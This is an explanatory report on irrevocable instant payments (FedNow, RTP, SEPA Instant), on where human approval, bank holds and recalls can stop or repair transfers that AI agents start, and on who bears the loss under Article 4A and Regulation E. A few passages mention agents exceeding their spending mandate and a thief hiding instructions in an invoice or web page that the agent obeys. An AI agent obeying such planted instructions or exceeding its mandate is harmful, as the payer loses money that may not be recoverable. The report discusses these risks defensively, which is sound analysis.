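# Irrevocable instant payments and human approval of transfers initiated by AI agents

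## How an instant payment becomes final and where a person can intervene

An instant payment system moves money between accounts at different banks within seconds, at any hour. Examples are FedNow and RTP in the United States, SEPA Instant for payments in euros, Faster Payments in the United Kingdom, Pix in Brazil and UPI in India. These systems mainly carry push payments, which a bank sends on the payer's instruction, unlike direct debits, which the payee collects. A payment becomes irrevocable at a set point, after which the payer can no longer withdraw the order. Settlement finality is a related rule that nobody can legally undo the transfer once the money has moved between the banks.

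Until recently, one could safely assume that a person had started each instant payment. The Federal Reserve (2020) limited its FedNow service to push payments partly because the sender must authorise and initiate each one, which lowers the risk of fraud. An AI agent, software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, can now propose or send such a payment. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, think agents could shift the start of payments away from explicit human instructions, although they describe adoption as still at an early stage. Having a person approve each payment first is the obvious safeguard when nobody can withdraw it afterwards, but whether irrevocability requires this depends on what else can stop or repair a bad payment.

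### Whose agent it is, and who approves

Some agents act for a bank's customer using software from an outside company. The money comes from the customer's own account, and the customer approves the payments. Nambiar (2025), in *Agentic commerce and the new checkout imperative for banks*, expects such agents to pay bills over instant systems and to pause or reroute payments when necessary. The bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's report from a banking conference, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Several of the largest American banks avoid this problem for now by letting outside agents view accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

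Inside a company, the agent works for the treasury or accounts department, and an employee with authority over the company's money approves its transfers. In September 2026, the payments company Ant International introduced a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). According to Shaffer's *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Payments*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, an agent can choose between FedNow, other real-time payments and ACH, the American system that processes payments in batches. It can also start a settlement when a company's liquidity reaches a threshold. The choice of network affects cost and speed, and also determines what the company can do if the payment turns out to be wrong.

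A bank may also run its own agent, for example to release customers' payments that its fraud software has stopped. The approver is then a bank employee, and the customer has no part in the decision. PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026), an interview with an executive of a company that sells payment software to banks, says that before removing a manual approval, a bank must be able to explain its confidence in the system and defend the resulting decision. This is a vendor's view, but it rightly makes the bank responsible.

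### One supplier payment from invoice to credit

Suppose a furniture maker owes a timber supplier $18,400, and its treasury agent reads the invoice on a Friday evening. The agent matches the invoice with a purchase order and proposes a payment. The payment is still only a record in the company's software, and anyone with access can delete it. A finance manager opens the proposal and consents to it. This step is approval before execution. The software then sends the order to the company's bank.

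Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), which governs payment services, the payer normally loses the right to revoke an order once the bank receives it, before any money has moved. The bank then carries out its checks, which in the FedNow design can include authenticating the sender, validating the payment and screening it under the bank's own procedures.

If the checks find no problems, the furniture maker's bank sends a message to FedNow, which validates the format and passes the contents to the supplier's bank. That bank confirms that it holds the account and intends to accept the payment. The Federal Reserve added this step to reduce misdirected payments. It should catch an account number that does not exist, but not necessarily a real account that belongs to a fraudster. FedNow then debits the account that the furniture maker's bank keeps at the Federal Reserve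 and credits that of the supplier's bank, which settles the payment and makes it final. FedNow notifies both banks, and the supplier's bank must make the money available to the supplier almost immediately.

Before the launch, the Federal Reserve's *Asked and answered* (2021) described a planned timeout of 20 seconds, with most payments settling in a few seconds. The clock was to start at the timestamp in the instruction from the payer's bank, so it would not include approval latency, the time between the agent's proposal and the person's decision. Slow approval can delay the supplier's payment, but it does not make the payment fail on the network.

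### Four places where a person can act

The furniture maker can first intervene before any invoice arrives, when someone sets the agent's mandate, its advance permission to pay within stated limits. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's advice to payment providers and merchants, recommends specifying the type of transaction, the amount, the permitted merchants or categories and the timing. The mandate should also state how much discretion the agent has over conditions the user left open. A mandate that covers only listed suppliers, up to $20,000 a payment, would stop a payment order for $184,000 or a payment to anyone not on the list, provided that software outside the agent enforces it. It would not stop the agent from paying the same timber invoice twice, since both payments are within the limits. A cap on each payment also doesn't limit total spending unless there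 is a daily cap too.

Approving the individual payment can catch the second timber payment if the manager checks the payment history, but it helps less against a forged invoice if the manager sees only the agent's summary. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an Internet-Draft that has not been adopted as a standard, describes how software could obtain approval for 50.00 and execute 5,000.00, change the payee, or reuse an earlier approval. The draft proposes refusing settlement whenever the system cannot establish current authority for the payment. An approval gives little protection unless the system ties it to one amount, one payee and one network, and allows it to be used only once. Goodwin would require approval only for higher-risk payments, such as those to unusual merchants, in atypical amounts or over a new payment network.

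A hold is a pause that a bank places on a payment order, or on incoming money, while it investigates. The bank employee who decides may know things the furniture maker cannot, such as that other customers have complained about the receiving account, but does not know whether the timber arrived. Holds are therefore better suited to fraud than to ordinary business mistakes. The payer's bank can pause an order before submitting it, and the FedNow design also allows the payee's bank extra time when it must decide, for legal or compliance reasons, whether to credit the account. In the European Union, however, the payer's bank may not refuse an authorised order that meets all the conditions of the customer's contract, unless other law prohibits the payment.

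A review after a payment is too late to stop it, but the reviewer can prevent another bad payment by narrowing the mandate or correcting the supplier's bank details. A prompt review also improves the odds of recovering the money, since a payee who received it by mistake or fraud may soon spend or move it. If the furniture maker has paid an honest supplier twice, a review on Monday morning may be soon enough, because the supplier can return the extra payment or set it against the next invoice.

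### Revocation, return requests, voluntary returns and reimbursement

After an instant payment settles, the payer has no right to revoke it. Banks can still ask for the money back, the payee can still return it, and in some cases a bank must compensate the payer whether or not the money is recovered. Writers on payments nevertheless often describe the payer's position as hopeless. PYMNTS's *Banks Deploy AI to Chase Stolen Funds After Instant Payments Clear*, for example, says that once funds leave an account "they cannot be recalled" and that institutions have no way to claw them back. This is wrong about how the systems work, although it may be close to the truth for money that a thief has already moved on.

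Payers have only a short time to revoke a payment order, which means withdrawing it on their own authority. European payers can revoke a payment scheduled for a later date until the end of the previous business day. For an immediate payment, the right ends when the payer's bank receives the order, and revoking it after that requires the agreement of the payment providers. If a payment initiation service (a company that instructs the bank on the customer's behalf) places the order, the right ends earlier, when the payer consents to the initiation. A customer whose agent works through such a service could therefore lose the right to revoke before the bank receives the order.

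Under New York law, a payer can cancel a payment order after the bank receives it, provided the cancellation arrives in time for the bank to act before accepting the order (New York State Senate, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, 2025). With an automated system, the payer may have only seconds. After acceptance, the payer needs the bank's agreement or a payment system rule that allows the cancellation. Once the payee's bank has accepted, even then the payer can cancel only unauthorised payments and those involving certain mistakes: a duplicate, a payee not entitled to the money, or an excessive amount. The payer is also liable for the bank's losses and legal fees from the attempt, unless an agreement or system rule provides otherwise.

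A return request, or recall, is a message from the payer's bank asking the payee's bank to send the money back. On FedNow, the payee's bank investigates the request and then either returns the amount or reports that it will not. Increase, a company that connects businesses to FedNow, says in its *Overview of FedNow* that the network supports return requests but that Increase does not offer them through its own interface. A business that uses FedNow through Increase could easily conclude that no such request exists. In Europe and the United Kingdom, a payer can ask for a recall before or after the payee receives the money, according to Tazapay's *Is a recall possible in the UK and in Euro (SEPA) payments*. If the payee has already received the money, it comes back through a debit made with the payee's consent or through a new transfer.

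According to the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025), the payee's bank has 15 banking business days, about three weeks, to answer a request to return a euro payment, whether instant or ordinary. The payee can refuse, and the bank must send a refusal if the payee has not responded by the deadline. The bank can also refuse if it cannot debit the amount from the payee's account. In cases of duplicate payment, technical error or fraud, the bank can agree to the return itself where the law or its contract with the payee permits, but only the payee can agree if the account number or amount was wrong. The *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS Short Presentation* (2025), from the French banking standards body CFONB, describes the recall of an ordinary euro transfer as a request involving numerous manual interventions.

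A recipient can return money voluntarily without any request between banks. When the timber supplier notices the second $18,400, it sends the money back as a new payment, and the original payment remains final. In the euro systems, the new payment can carry a code marking it as a reimbursement.

Reimbursement is compensation from a bank, and the payer can receive it even if nobody recovers anything. European law requires the payer's bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a recall succeeds after the bank has refunded its customer, the European Payments Council allows the bank to credit the recovered money to one of its own accounts. When an agent initiates the payment, much will depend on whether it counts as "unauthorised". A customer whose agent goes beyond its mandate will want to show what the mandate was, so Goodwin advises keeping a retrievable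 record of what the consumer reviewed and authorised, and when.

### Cards and batch payments

Card payers can use a chargeback, which is stronger than a request. The cardholder disputes a charge, and their bank takes the money back under the card network's rules. The merchant can contest the dispute with evidence but cannot end it just by refusing consent. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* set out in 2021 the time limits for disputes over goods that never arrived because the merchant had failed. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, lists the same limits as current.

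Batch payments fall somewhere in between. PaymentsJournal's *Instant, Irrevocable Payments Demand a Fraud Prevention Reboot* (2026) attributes the protections of ACH largely to the lag between initiation and settlement. After settlement, a company can send a reversal to correct certain errors, within a time limit set by Nacha, the body that writes the ACH rules. But the reversal can fail if the payee's account doesn't hold enough money. The Clearing House (2021), a bank-owned payments company, was asked about a business that tried to reverse a duplicate payment and had the reversal returned for insufficient funds. It answered that the business could try again, but only within the original time limit. ACH has return requests too. Since April 2025, a rule described in Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024) has required the payee's bank to report the status of a request within ten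 banking days.

| Method | Time allowed for starting it | What success depends on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa dispute | Usually 120 days from processing or expected delivery; at most 540 days from the transaction in some cases of late delivery | Network rules and evidence | Chargeflow |
| ACH reversal | Must reach the payee's bank within five banking days after settlement | An eligible error and money in the account | Nacha |
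| Euro recall for a duplicate or technical error | Ten banking business days | Consent, or the bank's legal power to debit, and money in the account | European Payments Council |
| Euro recall for fraud | 13 months | The same | European Payments Council |
| Euro request by the payer, for a wrong account number, a wrong amount or no stated reason | 13 months | The payee's consent and money in the account | European Payments Council |

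Instant payments are no easier to undo than card payments, even though the euro time limits for fraud are longer than most card limits. A payer has 13 months to request the money back but cannot require its return.

### Does irrevocability force approval before execution?

The furniture maker has a clear reason to want a person to approve its instant payments. A buyer who pays by card can dispute the payment months later, even if they never looked at it before. But the company can stop an instant payment by its own decision only until its bank starts processing the order, so any control it wants has to operate before then.

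That argument concerns timing and does not establish that the control has to be a person. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) reports that Singapore's central bank wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves money. Software can perform such checks. Some losses from irrevocable payments can also be recovered. A regular supplier will probably return a duplicate payment, and a bank may have to reimburse the payer. A low enough payment limit keeps the worst-case loss small. Human approval of each payment seems necessary only where a person would catch errors that the mandate and the automatic checks miss, and where the resulting loss would be too large to rely on asking the recipient to return the money.

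## FedNow and RTP: American payments that can be returned only by request

The United States has two instant payment systems. The Clearing House launched RTP in 2017, and the Federal Reserve Banks launched FedNow in 2023. On both, banks can do more about a bad payment before the payee receives the money than afterwards, and some of their tools leave enough time for a person to decide.

### When a payment becomes final

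Subpart C of Regulation J, the Federal Reserve Board's regulation on payments through the Reserve Banks, governs FedNow. Under eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2026), a Reserve Bank has paid the payee's bank once it credits that bank's account or sends the bank the payment order, whichever comes first.

An operating circular that binds every bank using FedNow adds the rule on finality. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022), settlement became final when FedNow recorded the debit and credit or notified the payee's bank of the credit, whichever came first, even if the banks could not yet see the change in their balances. The Reserve Banks have since revised the circular, most recently in April 2026, but the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) still make a payment final when FedNow records the two entries.

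A payee's bank that accepts the payment must pay its customer "immediately". Eight commenters wanted the Board to define this as ten seconds. The Board left the word undefined so that its meaning could change as instant payments developed (Federal Register, 2022). The current procedures allow no more than a few seconds.

FedNow now enforces the 20-second timeout that the Federal Reserve planned in 2021, and rejects a payment if the time runs out before settlement. Each payee's bank reserves part of the 20 seconds for its own response, and FedNow checks that enough time remains. The clock starts when the payer's bank time-stamps the message, so a bank that wants an employee to review an agent's payment has to arrange for the review to happen before then.

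This speed also creates a risk of duplicates. A bank that receives no response should wait at least 25 seconds from the time stamp, then ask FedNow for the payment's status. If FedNow has no record of the message, the bank can resend it under the same identifier, and a check for unique identifiers should prevent two copies from settling. But the check does not compare invoices. If the furniture maker's agent receives no confirmation and gives its bank a second order for the same $18,400, the bank will probably send it under a new identifier, and FedNow will process it as a separate payment.

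RTP reaches much the same result under private rules. Its banks settle through a joint account that they fund in advance at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The payer's bank cannot revoke a payment after submitting it to the network, so a payment becomes irrevocable slightly before it settles. RTP also has a message for requesting the return of funds, but the payee's bank may refuse the request.

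Both networks now carry payments of up to $10 million. RTP raised its limit to that amount in February 2025, and FedNow followed in November with an increase from $1 million, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). However, FedNow limits each sending bank to $100,000 per payment unless the bank changes its settings. If the furniture maker's agent ordered a payment of $184,000 instead of $18,400, FedNow would reject it if the bank had kept the default limit. If the bank had raised its limit to $10 million, the payment could go through unless the bank or the company had stricter controls.

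### Cancellation under Article 4A

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all 50 states have adopted, sets the rules for funds transfers. Regulation J applies it to every FedNow transfer, including consumers' transfers, although federal consumer law prevails where the two conflict. Under New York's version, once the payee's bank has accepted an order, it may agree to cancel it only if the payment was unauthorised or resulted from certain mistakes. These exceptions do not give the payer a right to the money.

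They also fit some of an agent's likely errors better than others. A second payment of the timber invoice is a duplicate, $184,000 is too much, and a fraudster who forged an invoice has no right to the money. But if the agent pays a genuine invoice a month early, or orders timber that nobody at the company wanted and pays the agreed price, the supplier is probably entitled to the money. The company then has no ground for cancelling the payment, even if the supplier's bank is willing to return it.

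A cancellation must also take effect at every link in the chain. The furniture maker sent an order to its bank, its bank sent one to the Reserve Bank, and the Reserve Bank sent one to the supplier's bank. Under Article 4A, a bank that has passed an order on cannot cancel its customer's order unless it also cancels its own. The 2022 circular released the Reserve Banks from any duty to cancel and required them only to forward the message. The Federal Reserve Board's *Collection of Checks and Other Items by Federal Reserve Banks* (2026) proposes allowing other intermediary banks in FedNow transfers, partly to support cross-border payments, and this would lengthen the chain.

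If a cancellation succeeds, the payee's bank can try to recover the money from the payee under the law of mistake and restitution, which requires people to return money they should not have received, subject to some defences. The 2022 circular let the payer's bank disclaim liability in its message for the other bank's losses and legal fees, and such a disclaimer gives the payee's bank another reason to refuse.

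### A FedNow return request step by step

Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays the timber invoice twice on a Friday evening, and a manager notices on Monday. Neither the manager nor the agent can send a return request, because only banks and their service providers exchange messages with FedNow. The furniture maker's bank sends the request, known as a camt.056, which identifies the original payment and gives a reason. The bank can ask for all or part of the money and should send the request within 60 calendar days of settlement, although that guideline does not apply to reports of fraud.

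FedNow checks the format and forwards the request to the supplier's bank, which must acknowledge receiving it. The supplier's bank should answer by midnight Eastern time on the next business day, in this case Tuesday. It can agree to return all or part of the money, refuse, or report that it is still investigating. An investigation should end within ten business days of the request.

FedNow enforces the deadline for answering a payment, but the deadlines for answering a return request are only strong recommendations. If the supplier's bank doesn't answer, the furniture maker's bank can send another request. The 2022 circular required the supplier's bank to make reasonable efforts to help investigate and remedy an error, but it didn't require the bank to return the money. A phone call may get a faster response when fraud is involved. Changes that took effect in January 2026 expressly allow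 the Reserve Banks to share banks' fraud contacts with other institutions (Federal Reserve Banks, 2025).

If the supplier's bank agrees, it should immediately send a payment return, known as a pacs.004. The return is an instant payment with the same checks and 20-second time limit, and it becomes final when it settles. The $10 million network limit applies to it, but any lower limit that the returning bank has set does not. The supplier's bank can also send a payment return without a request, for example when it cannot credit the money to an account.

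If the payee has spent some of the money, the payee's bank may return what is left if the payee consents or the bank has a legal right to debit the account. If nothing is left, the bank would have to use its own money, which it has little reason to do. The payer can then sue the payee, but a judgment against a thief who has emptied the account may be worthless. Even solvent recipients sometimes refuse to return money, and Citigroup sued lenders over a payment it had sent by mistake in 2020.

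The Federal Reserve Banks' public procedures contain no figures on how often return requests succeed or how much money they recover, and the section on fraud reporting is not public. A company deciding which of its agent's payments need approval therefore has to guess how much of a bad payment it would get back.

A payer has a stronger claim if they were responding to a request for payment, a message that a business or individual sends through FedNow to ask for money. A payer's bank can let its customer approve these requests automatically, which would suit an agent. The bank that sends the request guarantees that it has a legitimate purpose, such as collecting a sum that the payer owes. If the guarantee was false, the payer's bank has 95 calendar days from settlement to seek the money back, and the other bank should answer within 20 business days. Complaints about the quality or delivery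 of goods do not normally count. The Reserve Banks refuse to judge these disputes, so a payer whose claim fails must pursue it elsewhere.

### Controls before the payee receives the money

| Control | Who uses it | Time for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Review before submission | Payer's bank | No network time limit |
| Network Intelligence | Payer's bank | No network time limit, since the query comes before the payment |
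| Negative list | Either bank | None during the payment; staff choose the entries in advance |
| Account activity thresholds | Payer's bank | None during the payment; staff choose the limits in advance |
| Rejection | Payee's bank | Part of the 20 seconds |
| Acceptance without posting | Payee's bank | Until midnight Eastern time on the next business day, or longer if the law may forbid both paying and returning the money |

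The payer's bank has the most freedom before it sends the payment. Article 4A does not require a bank to accept a customer's order unless it has agreed to, so the bank can question or reject an agent's payment. To help it decide, the bank can use Network Intelligence to query FedNow about the receiving account and get data on that account drawn from activity across the network. The tool is new. The September version of the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2025) had no section on it. The current public version leaves out the details, so outsiders cannot judge how well the tool identifies fraudsters' accounts.

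A forged invoice often combines the real supplier's name with the thief's account number. Article 4A lets the payee's bank rely on the number alone unless it knows that the name and number identify different people. In 2022, commenters asked the Board to make the Reserve Banks check for such mismatches, and the Board refused because the checks would slow payments. The Reserve Banks later announced a service called Payee Name Verification, which they expected to offer in 2026. A name check would help a manager who otherwise sees only the agent's summary.

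A negative list contains accounts at other banks that a bank will not pay, will not accept money from, or both. FedNow rejects a payment if the routing and account numbers match an entry exactly. Each bank has its own list and cannot see the others, so a thief's account that one bank has blocked can still receive money from other banks.

Account activity thresholds reject payments once an account exceeds a set number or total value of payments within a chosen period. ABA Banking Journal's *FedNow adds risk mitigation feature, boosts transaction limit* (2025) reports that the Reserve Banks introduced them in June 2025. They could stop an agent that kept paying the same invoice, even if each payment was within its mandate. But the bank chooses the thresholds for its own purposes, and $36,800 in one evening may not look unusual for a furniture maker.

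The negative list and the thresholds are not completely reliable, because FedNow gives each check a limited time and continues the payment without it if it takes too long. FedNow logs a warning, which bank staff can find in a daily report or by searching for the payment, but the money may be gone by then.

Acceptance without posting gives a person the most time once the payment is on the network. The payee's bank takes the money, and settlement between the banks becomes final, but the payee's bank does not yet credit the payee. It may withhold the credit only if it has reasonable cause to believe that the payee is not entitled or permitted to receive the payment. Eleven commenters asked the Board to allow a delay for any suspected fraud. The Board kept the narrower wording to protect the speed of payments, but it added possible fraud to its official commentary as an example of reasonable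 cause. RTP has a similar option.

If the payment arrives on a Friday evening, the payee's bank has until midnight on Monday to pay the payee or return the money. A compliance officer can make inquiries, and the payer may notice the mistake over the weekend. The payer may also be able to cancel the order without the bank's consent, because under Regulation J the bank has not yet accepted it, and Article 4A allows an unaccepted order to be cancelled if the notice arrives early enough. The 2022 circular required the payee's bank to refund the money promptly after such a cancellation. However, the payer cannot arrange this delay in advance. It happens only if the payee's bank becomes suspicious, and a duplicate payment to an established timber supplier gives the bank no reason to be.

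### Who bears the loss when a company's agent is wrong

If the money does not come back, a company's liability depends first on whether it authorised the order or is bound by it under the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. On this view, the AI agent's payments are the furniture maker's own.

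It would probably not help the company much to argue that an AI agent with broad discretion is more like an employee, who does not always bind the employer when exceeding their authority. An employer is usually bound if it gave others good reason to believe that the employee had authority, and a company that connects an agent to its bank account has arguably done that.

The company and its bank agree on a security procedure for verifying orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can charge the company even for an unauthorised order. To avoid the loss, the company must prove that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who had gained access through its own systems or information. An agent with valid credentials will normally pass the procedure, whether or not the payment makes sense. If a thief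 hides instructions in an invoice and the agent follows them, the company will struggle to prove that the thief did not gain access through its systems.

A company can protect itself better by giving its bank written restrictions, such as not to accept an order above $20,000 without a named manager's approval. If the bank accepts an unauthorised order that breaches a restriction, it cannot rely on the security procedure, provided that it had a reasonable opportunity to act on the restriction and that its contract with the company did not rule the restriction out. The bank also can't easily claim that it believed the agent had authority. A rule requiring human approval therefore protects the furniture maker better if the bank knows about it than if it exists only in the agent's settings.

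The company and the bank can also agree on a procedure for detecting errors. If the company follows it and the bank does not, Article 4A makes the bank bear the loss from a duplicate, excessive or misdirected payment that the procedure would have caught. A bank has no such protection when it sends payments to FedNow. The Federal Reserve Banks stated in the 2022 circular that they would not use their security procedures to detect errors in a message. A bank was bound by any message that passed a commercially reasonable procedure, even if no one had authorised the message.

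The law is clearer if the bank's own agent makes the mistake. If the agent turns an $18,400 order into a payment of $184,000, Article 4A allows the bank to charge its customer only $18,400, and the bank must try to recover the rest from the payee. The same rule applies if the agent sends a payment twice. A bank that uses an outside company's software is still responsible to the Reserve Banks for the messages it sends, since the circular treated messages from a bank's service provider as the bank's own.

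The customer may still bear some losses. A bank does not have to pay for consequential losses, such as a contract the customer lost because a payment was late, unless it has expressly agreed to in writing. The Board defended this protection in 2022, arguing that it would help banks offer instant payments faster and at lower cost.

### Who bears the loss when a consumer's agent is wrong

Consumers have stronger protection under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the rule that implements it. The bank must reimburse a customer for an "unauthorized" transfer, except for a limited share of the loss. That share is usually no more than $50 if the customer promptly reports a lost or stolen card or code. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

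A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. This definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a means of access to the account, such as a card or password. The regulation's official commentary applies this exception even when that person exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. The consumer remains fully liable until they tell the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

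If a customer gives an agent their bank login and tells it to spend at most $300 on a flight, and it spends $900, the customer probably bears the loss. That holds whether the agent counts as a person the customer gave access to or as a tool the customer used to make the transfer. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the software itself does not fit the definition, although the company that runs it might.

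The classification matters more if a thief deceives the agent, for example with a hidden instruction on a web page. The official commentary to Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the means of access from the consumer through fraud or robbery. Here the customer gave the login to the agent willingly, and the thief never had it. The customer can argue that the thief initiated the transfer without authority. The bank can answer that the transfer came from an agent the customer had given access to. Both arguments seem reasonable, and the text of the regulation does not settle the question.

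Requiring a customer's approval before execution may prevent a fraudulent payment, but if the customer is fooled too, the approval would make a refund less likely. Someone who approves a payment to a false merchant has arguably initiated the transfer, and Regulation E generally gives no refund to people whom fraudsters persuade to send money. In 2022 the Board supported examining Regulation E as a possible way to strengthen protection for instant payments, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is responsible for that rule.

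A mistake by the bank's own agent is easier to deal with because Regulation E covers incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. If the agent sends $900 when the customer ordered $300, the bank has to correct the error.

The company behind an outside agent might also be liable. Regulation E applies in full to a company that issues consumers a means of access to their bank accounts without an agreement with the bank. It is unclear whether a company issues such a means of access if its agent only stores the customer's own login. The large banks that bar outside agents from moving money avoid these disputes for now.

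## SEPA Instant: the ten-second limit and the time left for approval

American banks can choose whether to join FedNow, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Instant Payments Regulation, requires any euro-area bank that offers ordinary euro transfers to offer instant ones too. Instant transfers must be available at all hours and cost no more than ordinary ones. Most banks provide them through SEPA Instant, the instant scheme of the Single Euro Payments Area.

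The payee's bank must make the money available, and confirm this to the payer's bank, within ten seconds after the payer's bank receives the order. This limit is half of FedNow's, and it is a legal duty that national authorities enforce with penalties.

Banks in the euro area had to be able to receive instant payments by 9 January 2025 and send them by 9 October 2025. In EU countries with other currencies, the deadlines are 9 January 2027 for receiving euro payments and 9 July 2027 for sending them. Payment institutions and electronic money institutions, which are licensed non-banks that hold customers' money, have until 9 April 2027 to do both in the euro area. If an AI agent in Milan tries to pay a supplier in Poland instantly, the supplier's bank may therefore still be unable to accept the payment.

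### When the ten seconds start

Under the Regulation, the ten seconds begin when the payer's bank receives a "payment order", which the 2015 directive on payment services defines as an instruction by a payer or payee requesting the execution of a payment. A draft that an agent has prepared and a treasurer has yet to accept does not fit this definition well, since nobody with authority has asked the bank to execute anything. The rules on checking the payee's name support this reading, because the bank must do the check after the payer has entered the payee's details and before the payer can authorise the transfer. There has to be a stage, then, at which the bank has the details but the ten seconds have not begun.

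The European Commission's *Q&As on IPR implementation* (2024), a staff document, supports this reading. It places the time of receipt after the customer has entered the details, seen the result of the name check and confirmed the payment. One answer covers a case close to that of an agent, in which a third-party provider submits the payment data electronically and the customer still has to authorise the payment. The clock then starts when the customer's authorisation reaches the bank. These answers do not bind any court, and staff revised the document in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Clarification of requirements of the Instant Payments Regulation* (2024). But even without them, the Regulation's own wording supports this reading fairly strongly.

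Suppose the furniture maker is in Germany and owes its timber supplier €18,400. Its agent works overnight, and a treasurer arrives in the morning.

| Time | Event | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | The agent sends the bank a draft payment | Not running |
| 02:00:02 | The bank reports that the supplier's name matches the account number | Not running |
| 08:10:00 | The treasurer authorises the payment, and the bank receives the authorisation | Starts |
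| 08:10:01 | The bank checks the balance, debits the account and sends the payment | Running |
| 08:10:04 | The supplier has the money, and its bank confirms this | Met |
| 08:10:10 | | Would have expired |

Approval takes six hours and ten minutes, but only the last four seconds count toward the Regulation's ten-second limit. If the invoice was due at midnight, the supplier may complain about the rest of the delay under the supply contract, but not under the Regulation.

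The result depends on whose consent the bank needs. If the furniture maker has told its bank to accept the agent's instructions without further approval, the bank receives a complete order at 02:00:00, and the supplier should have the money by 02:00:10. A policy that the treasurer reviews every payment then has no effect unless the company's own software holds the order back. The company gets firmer protection if it arranges for the bank to require the treasurer's signature too. By the staff's reasoning, the order is incomplete until that second signature arrives, and a malfunctioning agent cannot bypass a signature that the bank requires.

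### Why a bank employee rarely has time to review

A bank has much less opportunity than the treasurer to have its own staff review a payment. Once it has the authorised order, it must immediately check that the conditions for the payment are met and that the account holds enough money, and then send the payment on. Projective Group, a consultancy, says that banks already offering instant payments commonly ran fraud checks outside the ten seconds, and it thought legislators were unlikely to have meant to end this practice. But Commission staff answered that a bank cannot run its validation checks before it time-stamps the order, and cannot add the time those checks take to the ten seconds.

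The Regulation's preamble contains good evidence about how manual review works under such a limit. Banks used to compare the payer and payee of each transfer with lists of people under EU sanctions. This flagged very many payments, most of them harmless, and banks rejected the flagged payments because nobody could investigate them in time. The Regulation therefore requires banks to check all their customers against the lists at least once a day, and forbids them to repeat the check during an instant payment. Staff can then spend as long as they need on a doubtful match.

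Fraud checks are harder to move out of the payment in this way, because suspicion often comes from the payment itself. Software can score a payment within a second or two, but it is less clear what a bank may do about a bad score. According to the 2024 answers, existing law does not appear to let a bank reject an instant payment because it suspects fraud, since the order may still meet every condition of the customer's contract. A bank may block a payment instrument, such as a card or a set of login details, if the contract allows it and the bank suspects misuse. The staff thought that this power did not cover a payment that a customer makes to a fraudster using their own login.

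If a thief has stolen an agent's credentials, the bank can block them and stop later payments. The bank has a weaker legal basis for stopping a payment when a forged invoice has deceived the agent, because nobody has misused the credentials. The company loses the same amount in both cases. Money laundering laws still apply and sometimes forbid a bank to make a payment. British banks, by contrast, have an express power to hold some payments while they investigate.

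The time limit can also lead an automated payer to send the same payment twice. If the payer's bank receives no confirmation within ten seconds, it must immediately restore the customer's balance and report that the payment failed. Banks objected that the money might have arrived even though the confirmation was lost. They asked for extra time to find out, which FedNow gives its banks, but the staff refused because a customer standing at a till needs to know whether to pay another way. An agent that sees a failed payment will probably send a new order at once. If the first payment did arrive, the supplier now has €36,800, and the furniture maker has paid only half of it. The loss falls first on the banks, which have to settle between themselves who bears it and will want the money back. The staff did rule out one source of duplicates, since a bank may not resend a failed payment without a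 new order from the customer.

### Orders scheduled for later and orders in bulk

A payer and its bank can agree on a set time for an instant payment. The Regulation then treats that time as the time of receipt, so the ten seconds start then, even if the bank has had the order for a week. A bank that lets customers schedule ordinary transfers must let them schedule instant ones.

Scheduling lets the furniture maker's treasurer approve a payment by not cancelling it. The agent might enter the timber payment on Tuesday at 02:00 for execution on Thursday at 10:00. Because the payer can revoke a scheduled order until the end of the previous business day, the treasurer has all of Tuesday and Wednesday to cancel it. The bank could presumably review the order during that time too, although it must still check the balance and the other conditions at the agreed time. However, a payment nobody looks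 at goes through. The delay is also of little use for an invoice that is already due, but most invoices arrive weeks before the due date.

The payer and the bank can also agree that the bank will execute a payment as soon as the payer supplies the money. A company could keep the agent's account nearly empty and approve payments by topping it up. This control is crude because €18,400 meant for timber could pay for something else the agent had ordered.

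Companies often send their bank a package of hundreds of orders in a single file. The bank must start unpacking the file immediately and finish as soon as possible, even at night and at weekends. The ten seconds for each payment start when the bank unpacks it, so the last payment in a large file can lawfully arrive some minutes after the treasurer authorised the file. Nobody can use those minutes for review, because the bank may slow down only to match capacity limits that the payment system has announced in advance. According to the staff, a file with one order does not count as a package.

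The more useful arrangement for an agent, earlier in the process, is for the bank to check the payees in a file, pay those whose names match and ask the customer to confirm the others. The European Commission's staff accepted this when a bank asked about it, provided that the customer had agreed to it in the contract. If the agent submits 300 invoices and six of the names do not match, the treasurer has only six payments to review.

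### Checking the payee's name

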